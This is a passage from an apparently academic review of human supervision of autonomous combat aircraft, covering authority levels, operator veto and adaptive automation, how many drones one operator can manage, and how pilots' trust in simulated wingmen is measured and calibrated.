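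Checking after the event still helped. The agents photographed 24 of the 26 soldiers and labelled 22 correctly, so they would have scored about 85% without human help, if the measure counts every soldier. Participants working under veto raised this to 88.5%, again a gain of about one soldier per mission.

This veto is weaker than the usual kind because the agent acted first and the participant could only undo the action. It is level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, with no countdown during which to object. An operator can relabel a soldier on a map at any time but cannot call back a missile that has hit, so the experiment offers little guidance on giving an operator a veto over weapons.

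The sample may also understate how much operators vary. Rebensky and colleagues excluded six people as outliers on their trust ratings or on how many photographs they took by hand. These extra photographs were the main way to check whether the agents had missed someone, so the exclusions may have removed some of the most and least suspicious operators.

### When the operator changes the level

In these comparisons, the aircraft's level of authority stayed fixed for the whole mission. Automation is adaptable if the operator can change its authority during the mission, and adaptive if the system makes the change. An operator might let the aircraft act on their own on a quiet flight out, then take back control of one of them near the target. But deciding who should do a task and telling the system adds to the operator's work.

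In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) measured both sides of this exchange in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. The participant commanded a team of up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. With a simple form of Playbook, the participant could call a play, which the robots carried out on their own, or steer robots manually by setting points for them to travel through. Miller and Parasuraman were among the researchers, so these were partly tests of their own design.

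In the first experiment, participants could not predict whether the opposing team would attack or defend. They won more often and finished sooner with the delegation interface. The second experiment examined whether the benefit came from the automation or from being able to choose. Participants did best when they could command their robots with both plays and manual control as they saw fit, although they rated their workload slightly higher. This is the clearest evidence that flexible authority can improve results as well as please operators.

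In the third experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues compared eight versions of the interface, which differed in how general an order could be and in whether a play could apply to one robot or to several at once. Flexible versions gave better results than restricted ones when participants had four robots, but not when they had eight. With eight, participants may no longer have had time to consider their options and used whatever was quickest, or there may have been too many robots to manage with any interface.

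The team also built a computer model of the operator's work, assigning a time to each step, and ran it repeatedly with random variation. Its estimates of how workload differed between interfaces closely matched the ratings people had given. A designer could use such a model to find out whether an extra option will demand too much attention before recruiting anyone to try it. The designer would still need a trial to find out which steps people really take.

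RoboFlag is a simple game in which a wrong decision loses a flag. The Xi'an simulation came much closer to a UCAV mission, but its evidence for flexible authority is weaker. The engineers asked test pilots to try flexible authority, high autonomy, and as much manual control as possible, and concluded that flexible authority was best.

Task times and performance differed between the arrangements, but the engineers report a clear lead for flexible authority only in the pilots' subjective ratings. They don't give the number of pilots, and they describe their own simulation as rough. Their conclusion is therefore evidence about what pilots like. A pilot may prefer more control without using it well. Similarly, Rebensky's participants rated consent higher on average than veto, although their accuracy was almost the same with both.

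Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*, set out the main argument for leaving changes in authority to the operator. If the system changes its own authority without the operator's knowledge or approval, the operator can no longer predict what it will do, and this may outweigh the benefits of the automation. The team, which again included Parasuraman, warned that delegation could also add to the operator's workload or make it uneven, and that time could be lost switching between tasks. An operator who stops watching a search to redraw one robot's route must then work out what the other robots have been doing.

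Freedy and colleagues' design is less strict than their argument. It was for ground robots and was still a proposal when they described it. The operator can set out a detailed plan or leave most of it to the automation, but a software controller also helps select the level of automation, using the operator's inputs and a measure of team performance. An on-screen assistant points out urgent problems and suggests what to do next, and the operator can switch it off. The system can therefore contribute to a change of authority, but the operator keeps at least part of the decision.

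### When the system changes the level

A strong reason to let the system change its own level of authority is that the operators who most need help may be too busy to ask for it or may not know that anything is wrong. Designers then have to decide what the system will treat as a sign of trouble and how much authority it may take.

Under PACT, the pilot agrees before the flight to limits on how the computer's authority can change. Each task has a normal level, a list of other levels to which it may move, and conditions for each change. During the flight, the computer triggers changes within those limits. Taylor and colleagues give the example of chaff, the strips of material that an aircraft releases to confuse enemy radar. The task normally runs at level 5, at which the computer releases chaff on its own. In certain circumstances, such as when less than 30% of the supply remains, the level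 may drop to 4, 2 or 0, but never to 3 or 1. The pilot can therefore regain control over the use of chaff as it becomes scarce.

Taylor and colleagues were mainly concerned with pilots who become disoriented and have a false sense of the aircraft's position or motion. They proposed that software should monitor the aircraft, the mission plan and the pilot's own state, using measures such as brain activity, heart rate and gaze. If the pilot was aware of the problem but could not overcome it, flight control would rise to level 4, so the computer would recover the aircraft unless the pilot revoked the action. If the pilot was unaware of the problem, flight control would rise only from level 1 to level 2, where the computer offers advice. The system that prevents collisions with the ground would rise from level 2 to level 3.

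Measurements of the pilot's body give the weakest warning in the most dangerous case, when the pilot wrongly believes that the aircraft is flying level. The pilot may then be calm, with relaxed brain activity and a normal heart rate, so the computer has to rely on the aircraft's height, speed and path towards the ground. Measuring the pilot's state is more useful once the pilot knows about the problem and is struggling with it.

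Pilots also had reservations about being overridden. Earlier researchers had proposed a "safety net" that would briefly take control from an incapacitated pilot, and they found it hard to win acceptance for the idea. Taylor and colleagues illustrated their own scheme with a walk-through of an imagined mission. Their design is careful, but they offer no measurements of how pilots would perform with it.

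The operator of an uncrewed aircraft doesn't feel its movements but can still be overloaded. In a study published in 2007, US Air Force researchers tested a system that helped the operator in a simulated UCAV task when it detected high mental workload. The system used physiological signals and a neural network, software that learns patterns from examples, to distinguish high from low workload during the task.

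Operators performed better when help came at a set threshold than when they had no help. Performance improved more when the researchers set the threshold for each operator separately than when they used a group average, presumably because people become overloaded at different points. Help at random times was less effective, so the improvement evidently came partly from the timing and not just from having extra help.

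An earlier laboratory experiment addressed the same problem with 36 people and a simpler task. In one group, a tracking task switched between manual and automatic control according to each person's brain activity. Each member of a second group received exactly the same sequence of switches as a partner in the first, and a third group received switches in random order. Matching the sequences let the researchers separate the effect of well-timed help from the effect of frequent switching. The results favoured help that followed the person's own state.

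A system can also monitor the operator's performance instead of their body. In another experiment, people supervised several uncrewed vehicles while looking out for changes on a display. Automation came on when their accuracy at spotting changes fell below a threshold. This improved accuracy and reduced workload more than automation that did not depend on their performance. The trigger needs no sensors on the operator, but it responds only after the person has begun to miss things, which in combat could include a missile site.

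Participants in these three experiments could not choose when help arrived. The results support well-timed help over badly timed help or no help, but they don't show whether the operators would have timed it better themselves. Freedy and colleagues' worry about unpredictability applies most strongly here, because the system would change its authority when an overloaded operator is least likely to notice. The operator might keep steering an aircraft that had stopped accepting manual commands, or neglect one that had started to need them.

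One possible compromise is for the AI system to decide when to propose a change in authority and for the pilot to decide whether to make it. STAR-SKY, the Rafale simulation that Paul and colleagues built, works this way. They also envisage a version that could take direct control without the pilot's approval when there is too little time to ask. The system would then be close to fully autonomous when a mistake would be hardest to correct.

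The mission scores were 64% with no assistance, 81% with the autopilot and 89% with the AI system. All three concern the pilot's own jet, so they are at best indirect evidence about authority over a separate UCAV. Paul and colleagues report no test of statistical significance and do not state how many people took part. Their average workload scores of 14.37, 13.37 and 12.62 are consistent with whole-number ratings from eight flights per mode. Each person flew each mode twice, so eight flights would mean only four participants.

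The strike results fit the same reconstruction. The example map in Paul and colleagues' account marks three objectives, so eight flights would give 24 strikes per mode. The reported miss rates would then correspond to eight, three and two misses, and the AI system would have hit just one more target than the ordinary autopilot. Other numbers of participants could produce the same percentages, but confirming a difference this small would take many more flights.

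Practice could also have raised the scores considerably, because the sessions ran in a fixed order, with the AI system last in each round of three. The mission stayed the same apart from details such as map coordinates, call signs and radio frequencies. By the sixth and last session, a pilot had already dealt with its refuelling, no-fly zones and missile threats five times. Rotating the order between participants, as Rebensky and colleagues did, would have spread the benefit of practice across the modes.

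The flight order that Paul and colleagues used allows a partial check on whether practice explains the difference in scores. Each pilot's second unassisted flight came immediately after the first flight with the AI system, so the pilot had more practice by then. If pilots still scored lower on the unassisted flight, practice alone would be a poor explanation. That comparison requires the scores for each session, but Paul and colleagues published only the average for each mode.

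## How many aircraft can one person supervise?

The pilots in the Rafale study managed only their own jets. A pilot who also commands several UCAVs has to divide attention among them, and while the pilot deals with one, the others must carry on alone or wait. The number of aircraft one person can supervise therefore depends on how long each can operate without help and how long it takes to help it.

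### The fan-out estimate

Researchers working with ground robots turned this idea into a simple estimate called fan-out:

aircraft per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long an aircraft can be expected to work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is the average time the operator needs to restore that level, including finding out what is wrong, deciding what to do and entering the order. If each aircraft can work alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to four others while the first works alone, making five in total.

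This assumes that each aircraft needs help just as the operator finishes with another. It also leaves the operator no rest, because five aircraft that each take 30 seconds out of every 150 fill all the operator's time. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, cite earlier research suggesting that operators should spend no more than 70% of their time on such interactions. At that limit, the operator in the example could handle only three aircraft.

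Mitchell and her or his colleagues' main correction concerns waiting.

 The aircraft may need help some time before it gets any, and Mitchell and colleagues divide this time into three parts. The aircraft waits while the operator works on its problem, while the operator is busy with another aircraft, and while the operator has not noticed that anything is wrong. Interaction time already includes the wait while the operator works on the problem, so the corrected formula adds only the other two:

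aircraft per operator = neglect time / (interaction time + queueing time + unnoticed time) + 1

Adding 30 seconds of such waiting to each interaction in the example lowers the estimate from five aircraft to three (120/60 + 1).

The correction counts waiting time as time the operator spent on the aircraft, so it penalizes slow service. Waiting also grows as aircraft are added, so a designer cannot use waiting times measured with three aircraft to decide whether eight are manageable. The estimate also depends on what counts as acceptable performance, which someone has to choose. A lower standard lengthens the neglect time and raises the estimate, even though neither the aircraft nor the operator has improved.

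### Four aircraft and a strike schedule

Mitchell and colleagues studied these waits at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in an experiment for Boeing. Each participant supervised four simulated aircraft on a SEAD mission with 19 targets to destroy in 30 minutes. The aircraft flew themselves along a prepared plan that brought them to each target 30 seconds early. An aircraft then had a 10-second window for arming its weapon and a 20-second window for firing it.

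The plan was disrupted by unexpected events, such as a new target, a new threat area or a fault that forced an aircraft to return to base. The 12 participants, most of them US military officers or officer cadets, each completed a quiet session with seven such events and a busy one with 13. Each person used one of four levels of decision support, so there were only three people at each level.

| Support | What the software provided |
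|---|---|
| Manual | A table of deadlines and expected arrival times |
| Passive | The same information as a colour-coded timeline |
| Active | The timeline, with busy periods highlighted and suggestions for delaying targets |
| Super active | The timeline, with automatic arming and firing unless the operator used a veto |

Scores were much lower in the busy session. The effect of the support level was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.076). In the busy session, people with super active support scored significantly higher than those with active support, who scored lowest. People with the plain table did about as well as those with the passive timeline.

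Active support seems to have failed because of a button that let operators ask to move a target's deadline. The chance of approval was 1 − e^(−t/450), where t is the notice given in seconds. A request made five minutes ahead had a 49% chance, and one made 30 seconds ahead had 6%. Participants knew only that earlier requests were more likely to be approved. The highlighting showed them possible problems up to 15 minutes ahead, and they tried to repair the whole schedule instead of dealing with the next few minutes. Moving one deadline often disrupted the same aircraft's later targets, and some people kept asking for a delay until the last moment while other aircraft waited. Operators with the plain table used the button only for deadlines they were about to miss.

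Super active support removed the routine work of arming and firing, but it did not prevent serious errors. Across the whole experiment, participants destroyed eight targets that they had been told in a message to spare, seven of them in busy sessions. These errors were more common under manual and super active support, though eight errors are too few to establish a difference between the levels.

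Problems that the operator had not noticed accounted for 63% of the waiting in the quiet session and 72% in the busy one, while queueing accounted for 5% and 11%. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that more autonomy can shorten queues and interactions but cannot remove the limit on how many aircraft a person can follow. Waiting due to unnoticed problems had a strong negative correlation with scores (r = −0.89). Part of this correlation is by design, because a missed target both lowered the score and added 30 seconds of waiting.

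The experiment also never varied the number of aircraft, so it doesn't establish how many one person can supervise. It does show how people respond when they are overloaded. One participant left an aircraft circling for over seven minutes, and it missed its three remaining targets, but two of the other aircraft stayed close to their plans. Another participant tried to keep all four aircraft going and missed deadlines with most of them. His results improved once he gave up on one aircraft's targets.

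### Predicting performance from a log

Fan-out gives a single number, but a commander may prefer to know what each extra aircraft would add. In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme estimate this from a log of which vehicle the operator was attending to at each moment and what every vehicle was doing. They use the log to work out how a vehicle's situation changes with and without the operator's attention, how long the operator takes to move to another vehicle, and which vehicle the operator chooses.

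A computer then simulates the mission by drawing at random from these records. It draws a switching time, picks a vehicle and draws a record of a similar interaction. When the interaction ends, it draws a record of how such a vehicle behaved when left alone. It repeats this cycle until the mission is over. Averaging 5,000 runs gives the expected result.

Crandall and colleagues tested the model with 64 people, who each directed teams of two, four, six and eight simulated vehicles. The vehicles had eight minutes to carry objects out of a building before it blew up. To pick up an object, the participant had to find a US city on a map, which stood in for identifying something in a camera image. Teams collected more objects as they grew from two to six vehicles, but teams of eight did not collect significantly more than teams of six. Larger teams also lost more vehicles in the explosion. The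 best team size therefore depends partly on how much it matters to lose a vehicle.

The researchers built the model using only the 16 participants who had no extra help, then predicted the results of three other groups. One group had software that suggested cities, one had vehicles that chose their own destinations after 15 seconds unless the participant objected, and one had both. To predict the effect of the city suggestions, for example, they shortened the map searches in the log by about five seconds on average, a reduction they had measured separately.

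Most predictions fell within the 95% confidence intervals of the observed results, but with only 16 people in each group, those intervals allow a fair amount of error. When participants had both kinds of help, the model predicted too many objects collected and too few vehicles lost at every team size. It also underestimated the losses of two-vehicle teams that chose their own destinations. Crandall and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that participants may have trusted these vehicles too much. The model changes only the part of the log that a new feature directly affects, so it does not account for any change in how closely people watch the vehicles. It also assumes that the vehicles work independently, which UCAVs in a coordinated attack would not.

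### Sharing aircraft between operators

If one person cannot attend to every aircraft, another might take over some of them. *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018) describes a NASA study in which six pairs of people shared either three or five simulated aircraft. One member of each pair watched a building in a city and the other watched a suburban road. They had to attack armed vehicles, track military ones, mark civilian ones and answer messages. An attack required a second aircraft's camera to confirm the target, so a participant with only one aircraft had to ask their partner for another.

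Pairs used manual control, camera management tools or a version of Playbook. That version had three plays, for watching a place, searching a route and preparing an attack, but the participant still had to fire.

| Average result | Manual | Camera tools | Playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 62% | 48% | 66% |
| Armed vehicles attacked correctly | 56% | 32% | 60% |
| Civilian vehicles marked | 58% | 60% | 66% |
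| Time to attack in the city | 65 seconds | 32 seconds | 33 seconds |

Playbook did not score significantly higher overall than manual control. Its clearest advantages were that participants attacked faster in the city and marked more civilian vehicles. The plays matched the participants' tasks almost exactly, and Fern and colleagues warn that a small set of plays would help less in a mission that kept changing.

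Pairs scored 62% with five aircraft and 55% with three. The gain came from marking civilians, and attacks and tracking did not improve significantly. Because participants rated their workload as moderate, Fern and colleagues suggest that pairs could have managed more than five aircraft. But participants tracked only 59% of the military vehicles, and people who don't notice what they miss may not feel overworked. The study had no group that worked without sharing, so it cannot show how much sharing helped. All 12 participants were young men who played video games for at least ten hours a week, and none had flown an aircraft or served in the military.

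### Why the number changes

A person's limit in one simulation is a poor guide to their limit in another. Mitchell and colleagues mention a study in which US Navy personnel managed up to 12 simulated Tomahawk missiles, but a missile in flight needs few decisions beyond a possible change of target. In *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment* (Lim, Choi and Yang, 2019), 30 people each handled six aircraft and completed over 95% of their tasks, but the aircraft followed fixed routes, and each task was to look for a target in a photograph and click one of two buttons. The four aircraft in the MIT experiment required much more thought.

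The agent's reliability also affects how many aircraft one person can supervise. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises an experiment in which participants supervised one or three aircraft. They took longer to choose routes when automation was high, because they stopped to check an aid they knew could be wrong. If checking adds 15 seconds to each 30-second interaction in the fan-out example, the estimate drops from five aircraft to three. By this estimate, an operator who skips the checks can supervise more aircraft, but will let more of the agent's mistakes through.

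Ruff and Calhoun also report that people worked faster when two consecutive tasks had similar authority levels than when one was highly automated and the other was not. Setting a separate level for every task can therefore slow the operator down, because they have to remember what the software will do in each.

Communication delay lengthens every exchange. If a 30-second interaction involves three exchanges and each reply arrives two seconds late, the interaction takes 36 seconds, and the estimate falls from five aircraft to four. The operator also learns of a problem later, so the aircraft waits longer for help.

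An operator who is also flying a fighter has far less time to supervise other aircraft. Each aircraft in the example needs a fifth of the operator's attention, so a pilot who spends half the time flying could supervise two, and one who spends 80% of the time flying could supervise only one. Even these estimates are optimistic, because a pilot evading a missile cannot postpone the manoeuvre to attend to a drone.

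### What CCA plans assume

The US Air Force's planning figure is two CCAs for each advanced fighter, the same ratio as in the Florida training event. At that ratio, the 150 or more CCAs it plans to acquire before fiscal year 2031 would be enough for about 75 fighters.

| Test or plan | Aircraft or vehicles per person | Does the person also fly? |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | 4 | No |
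| Crandall and colleagues | 2 to 8 | No |
| Fern and colleagues | 1.5 or 2.5 on average | No |
| Lim and colleagues | 6 | No |
| Florida training event, 2025 | 2 | Yes |
| Air Force planning figure, 2024 | 2 | Yes |

Two aircraft looks cautious compared with the numbers in the simulations, but those participants had no aircraft of their own to fly. Some simulator studies have given pilots three or four wingmen as well as a fighter to fly. Even so, flying in those studies may take less attention than it would in combat. In the Munich trial, for example, pilots left most of the flying to the autopilot.

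The planning figure also describes how many aircraft to buy, which may differ from how many a pilot commands at once. Some CCAs will be under repair, and one pilot might command four while another flies without any.

The fan-out arithmetic can also show how long each of two wingmen must work without the pilot's attention. Suppose a fighter pilot can spend 20% of the time supervising them and each interaction takes 10 seconds. The pilot can then give each wingman 10 seconds in every 100, so each must work acceptably on its own for the other 90. If a fight changes so quickly that a wingman needs new orders every 30 seconds, the pilot cannot supervise even one, because that would take a third of the pilot's time.

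## How is trust in a simulated wingman measured, and what changes it?

A pilot who can spare each wingman only 10 seconds in every 100 has little time to check its work. A pilot who trusts the wingman too little spends that time checking things it has already got right, while one who trusts it too much may not notice a fault for minutes. Researchers therefore want to know how much a pilot trusts an agent at each point in a mission, and whether the agent's performance justifies that trust. They can't measure trust directly, so they infer it from people's reports, behaviour and physiological responses.

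### Ratings, actions and bodily signals

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. In one established questionnaire, the Trust Perception Scale for human-robot interaction, people rate a machine from 0 to 100 on qualities such as dependability, responsiveness and predictability. Like the NASA-TLX, it is usually given after a mission, so each rating covers all the changes in trust during that mission. Researchers would have to stop the mission to ask more often.

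Researchers can also count how often a person accepts the agent's advice, checks it first, rejects it or takes over. The simulator logs these actions without interrupting anyone, but they depend on more than trust. Time pressure can make even a distrustful pilot accept advice, while a pilot with nothing else to do may check advice that is almost certainly right.

In the easier of the two missions in the Air Force Academy's Autonomous Flight Testbed, participants can choose whether to send the autonomous F-16s, so sending them may reflect trust. Sending them in the harder mission does not, because participants have no choice. Holec and colleagues planned to compare trust across the two missions, and between Air Force pilots and other people, but left the results for a later paper.

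Researchers can record bodily signals continuously, without requiring the pilot to decide anything. They can track the pilot's gaze and use a wristband to record the pulse and the small changes in the skin's electrical conductance that come with sweating. But a pilot's heart may beat faster because the agent has made a mistake, because a missile is approaching or because a tight turn is physically hard work, and researchers cannot tell these causes apart from the wristband data.

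*Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why measures of trust often disagree. Questionnaires mostly capture how trustworthy a person believes a system is, whereas actions also depend on outside factors, such as how risky the situation seems. Researchers also record actions and bodily signals during the mission but give questionnaires afterwards. A weak correlation between a questionnaire and a log of actions therefore doesn't mean that either is faulty.

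Hartzler and colleagues developed the Continuous Online Numerical Score (CONS) to close the gap in timing. It is a short rating that participants can update at any moment during a mission. They tried it with 28 people in a simulated search for tornado survivors in Houston. Each participant directed four or eight drones, and the software suggested flight paths. The suggestions alternated between good and poor every three minutes, without warning. A poor path might leave the search area or cross smoke that could damage the drone. Participants could accept or reject a path with or without inspecting it first.

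Hartzler and colleagues found that actions indicating high trust were more common when people had reported high trust. The agreement is encouraging, but some of it may come from a common cause. Someone who inspects a path and sees that it runs through smoke has a reason both to reject the path and to report lower trust.

Scielzo and Lin describe how researchers later used the ratings from this experiment to build a preliminary model that classified people's trust from their eye movements. Such a model could eventually measure trust without asking people to rate it. But because it learns to reproduce the ratings, it will also learn any errors people make in judging or reporting their own trust.

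### When trust matches the agent

Judging whether a pilot's trust in an agent is calibrated requires knowing both how much the pilot trusts it and how well it performs. Suppose a wingman classifies 100 radar contacts as real targets or decoys and gets 70 right. Two pilots each follow its advice 70 times.

| Wingman's advice | Pilot A follows | Pilot A rejects | Pilot B follows | Pilot B rejects |
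|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (70 contacts) | 49 | 21 | 65 | 5 |
| Incorrect (30 contacts) | 21 | 9 | 5 | 25 |

Pilot A follows the wingman's good and bad advice equally often and gets 58 classifications right, fewer than the 70 they would have got by accepting everything. Pilot B can usually tell when the wingman is wrong and gets 90 right. Both pilots accept the wingman's advice at the same overall rate, so you cannot tell from that rate alone whether a pilot's trust is calibrated.

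Researchers call it disuse when a person doesn't use an agent that would have done better, and misuse when a person defers to one that does worse. One wrong decision doesn't establish either. A pilot who can't check a wingman that is right 95% of the time should follow it, even though it will be wrong about once in every 20 decisions.

Glenn Taylor's *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (2022) uses a definition of trust that compares three probabilities: the agent's real chance of succeeding at a task (p_auto), the pilot's estimate of that chance (p_trust), and the pilot's own chance of succeeding by hand (p_man).

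over-trust: p_trust > p_man > p_auto

under-trust: p_trust < p_man < p_auto

For example, a pilot might identify 75% of contacts unaided, while the wingman identifies 60%. The pilot over-trusts the wingman if he or she believes it identifies 85%. If the pilot believes it identifies 70%, the estimate is still too high, but the pilot will rightly keep the task. By this definition, an error in trust matters only when it leads the pilot to assign the task to the wrong party.

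The real chance of success is usually the hardest of the three to find, because it varies with the situation and a new aircraft has no long record. In a simulator, the experimenter can set that chance.

### Good and bad advice in an F-16 simulator

Scielzo and Lin used that advantage in one of the few trust experiments built around CCAs. Half of their 28 participants were military pilots, who averaged about 1,600 flying hours, and the other half had little or no flying experience. Each participant flew four SEAD missions of up to 15 minutes in an F-16 simulator and commanded four CCAs through a tablet mounted in the cockpit.

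Every mission had five contacts, each a real target or a decoy. The CCAs combined their sensor readings into a confidence score for each contact, and under the rules of engagement, participants were to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. When the experimenter made the advice bad, the score was misleading. Participants could open the readings from each CCA to check the combined score. After they attacked a contact or dismissed it as a decoy, a report showed whether they had been right. In two of the missions, some fishing boats turned hostile, and participants had to steer around the area where the boats could detect them.

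The tablet also showed the CONS rating, from 1 (lowest trust) to 5 (highest). Participants could change it at any time, and it blinked if they had not done so for 45 seconds. Scielzo and Lin grouped the missions into those with good advice and those with bad advice. Average trust was 3.82 in the good-advice missions and 2.37 in the bad-advice missions, a large and statistically significant difference. Participants also followed more of the recommendations and identified contacts more accurately in the good-advice missions.

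These trust averages give extra weight to ratings that participants entered soon after a report on a contact. This makes the averages more sensitive to the quality of the advice and so helps detect changes in trust. It may also exaggerate how far trust moved over the whole mission, because participants were rating the CCAs just after learning whether the advice was right.

A more serious problem is that Scielzo and Lin's design table and the text of their results contradict each other about whether missions 3 and 4 had good advice, though they agree about missions 1 and 2.

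| Mission | Advice on the five contacts, from the design table | Advice on the five contacts, from the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 bad, then 2 good | 3 bad, then 2 good |
| 2 | 5 good | 5 good |
| 3 | 5 bad | 3 good, then 2 bad |
| 4 | 2 good, then 3 bad | 5 bad |

The "good" group consists of missions 2 and 3, and the "bad" group of missions 1 and 4. According to the text, the advice was correct for eight of ten contacts in the good group and two of ten in the bad group. According to the table, the figures are five and four, a difference that could hardly explain such a large gap in trust. The text is more plausible, because trust in mission 3 was significantly higher than in missions 1 and 4 and did not differ significantly from trust in mission 2, where both versions have all the advice correct. The table implies that people trusted five wrong answers in mission 3 as much as five right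 ones in mission 2, which would be strange, especially since a report followed each decision.

The contradiction also affects Scielzo and Lin's conclusion about first impressions. They argue that the advice at the start of a mission anchored trust, and that a later change in its quality made no significant difference. But even if the text is correct, the mission that started well also had mostly good advice, and the one that started badly and later improved had mostly bad advice. Participants may have responded to the quality of most of the advice rather than to what came first. A mission with two good recommendations followed by three bad ones would help distinguish the two explanations. The table describes mission 4 this way, and trust was low in that mission. If the table is right, this result counts against the importance of first impressions.

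Scielzo and Lin also examined whether trust goes with better performance. They measured performance by how accurately participants identified contacts and how often participants followed recommendations. The continuous score had no statistically significant correlation with either measure. Their discussion treats the score as related to performance and describes higher trust as leading to better performance when the advice was good, but their results for the continuous score don't support this.

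Scores on the Trust Perception Scale, which participants filled in after each mission, correlated with identification accuracy (r = 0.41) and with following recommendations (r = 0.48). But participants already knew how they had done, which could have affected their ratings. Good advice would also have raised both trust and accuracy, even if trust had no effect on accuracy. And the correlations come from about 70 to 80 missions flown by the same 28 people, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent observations would.

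The heart-rate results are even weaker. The simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless wristbands and there were mistakes in the procedure, so only the pilots' data were usable. Scielzo and Lin compared each pilot's heart rate within 30 seconds of a report on a contact with the rate during the rest of the mission. On a logarithmic scale, it averaged 0.03 below the pilot's baseline near the reports and 0.01 below it at other times. The difference was statistically significant, but it is only about 7% of the standard deviation, far too small to reveal a pilot's trust from moment to moment. The 30 seconds before a report would also often include the attack, which could affect heart rate for reasons unrelated to trust.

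Pilots scored higher than non-pilots on a questionnaire about general willingness to trust technology (3.96 against 3.58 out of 5). They were about 17 years older on average, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of flying experience from the effect of age.

CAE USA, which employed both Scielzo and Lin, paid for the study, and several of its staff had helped develop the CONS rating that the study was meant to validate. The main finding, that people trust good advice more than bad, is unsurprising and does not depend on the company's interests. The recommendation that other researchers adopt the rating would be stronger if an independent group had made it.

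### Trust in a real cockpit

An agent's poor decision in a simulator cannot kill anyone, so researchers in Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), also studied trust in real aircraft, with pilots flying on the understanding that an agent was in control. Because the agent controlled the pilot's own aircraft rather than a separate drone, trusting it too much could put the pilot's life at risk.

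Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, studied nine pilots in nine dogfight scenarios. Each pilot worked on a separate mission-management task while monitoring the agent. They measured three possible signs of trust during the flight: whether the pilot disengaged the agent, how often the pilot checked on it, and mental workload. They then compared these signs with conventional trust ratings.

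The experiment showed that researchers could collect such measures during demanding flights. Highland and colleagues left it to future work to determine whether each pilot's trust was too high, too low or about right. That requires a separate measure of the agent's performance, because a pilot who disengages the agent may trust it too little or may have correctly judged that it was doing badly.

Judging the agent in a dogfight is difficult. In *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario* (2024), six students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School rated how appropriately an agent behaved in dogfights against opponents of low, medium and high difficulty. Their ratings varied with the opponent's difficulty, so a pilot who has seen the agent only in easy fights may have a poor idea of how it will behave in a hard one.

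In those flights a human pilot carried out the agent's directions. This was safer than letting untested software move the controls, as it did in later flights, but it makes the ratings harder to interpret. The pilot may have smoothed out an abrupt manoeuvre or avoided a dangerous one, so the students were partly rating the pilot, not just the agent.

Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, also used agents that only appeared to control the aircraft. They studied how pilots divide their attention between monitoring the agent, which keeps them safe, and their other mission tasks. During real combat manoeuvres, participants did tasks related to the fight, with and without a system designed to calibrate their attention. The researchers recorded gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust. With the system, task performance and trust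 rose and workload fell.

The improvement in the tasks is a clear benefit, but the rise in trust is harder to interpret. Higher trust is an improvement only if pilots had been trusting the agent less than it deserved. An attention system that made pilots comfortable with a poor agent would also raise trust. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to vary the agent's performance and see whether the system lowers trust when the agent does badly.

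### When one wingman fails

All these pilots judged one agent or one combined recommendation. A pilot with several CCAs also has to decide what one aircraft's mistake implies about the rest. Laboratory studies have found a "pull-down" effect, in which one unreliable machine lowers people's trust in the reliable machines alongside it. A pilot with four CCAs might therefore check three reliable aircraft because the fourth made an error.

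*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment by Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues, who tested whether one unreliable collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) reduces pilots' trust in the others. In a cockpit simulator, 13 experienced fighter pilots each monitored four CCAs, reported anything unusual and chose one to strike a ground target. Four of the six scenarios included an unreliable CCA, but it did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the others.

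The researchers also gave some of the CCAs different names and suggested that their capabilities differed, to see whether this would help pilots judge each one separately. It had no apparent effect, and Lyons thought this might be because the scenarios didn't give pilots enough reason to use the different capabilities.

With only 13 pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate pull-down effect, and Lyons called for replication. The pilots' instructions may also have reduced the effect. A pilot asked to work out which of four aircraft is misbehaving will naturally think about them one at a time, while a pilot who is busy flying and notices only that "one of the drones" did something odd may be more inclined to distrust them all.

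It is also unclear whether pilots should keep trusting the other aircraft, because that depends on the cause of the failure, which they may have no way of seeing. An error caused by one CCA's damaged sensor is little evidence about the rest. But if the error comes from software that all four share, the other three may make the same mistake in the same circumstances, and the pilot's continued trust in them would be poorly calibrated.

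Workload was higher with the unreliable CCA than with the reliable ones, and pilots who reported more trust reported less workload. Dolan takes this as a hint that trust might reduce the mental effort of supervising unreliable machines. The effect might equally run the other way, since an aircraft that makes no errors is easier to supervise and easier to trust.

### Showing the agent's confidence and reasoning

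An agent can show pilots how confident it is or why it is acting as it is, which researchers call transparency. They hope pilots will then rely on the agent when it is likely to be right and step in when it is likely to be wrong.

Taylor describes a virtual-reality testbed in which an agent flies a dogfight while the pilot does other work and can take over at any time. The pilot's head-mounted display shows three cues. The first is the agent's classification of its position as offensive, neutral or defensive. The second is the chance of winning, for example 75% within the next 30 seconds, which a separate assessor estimates from the agent's record in similar situations. The third warns of hard turns a few seconds before they happen, so that the pilot can brace.

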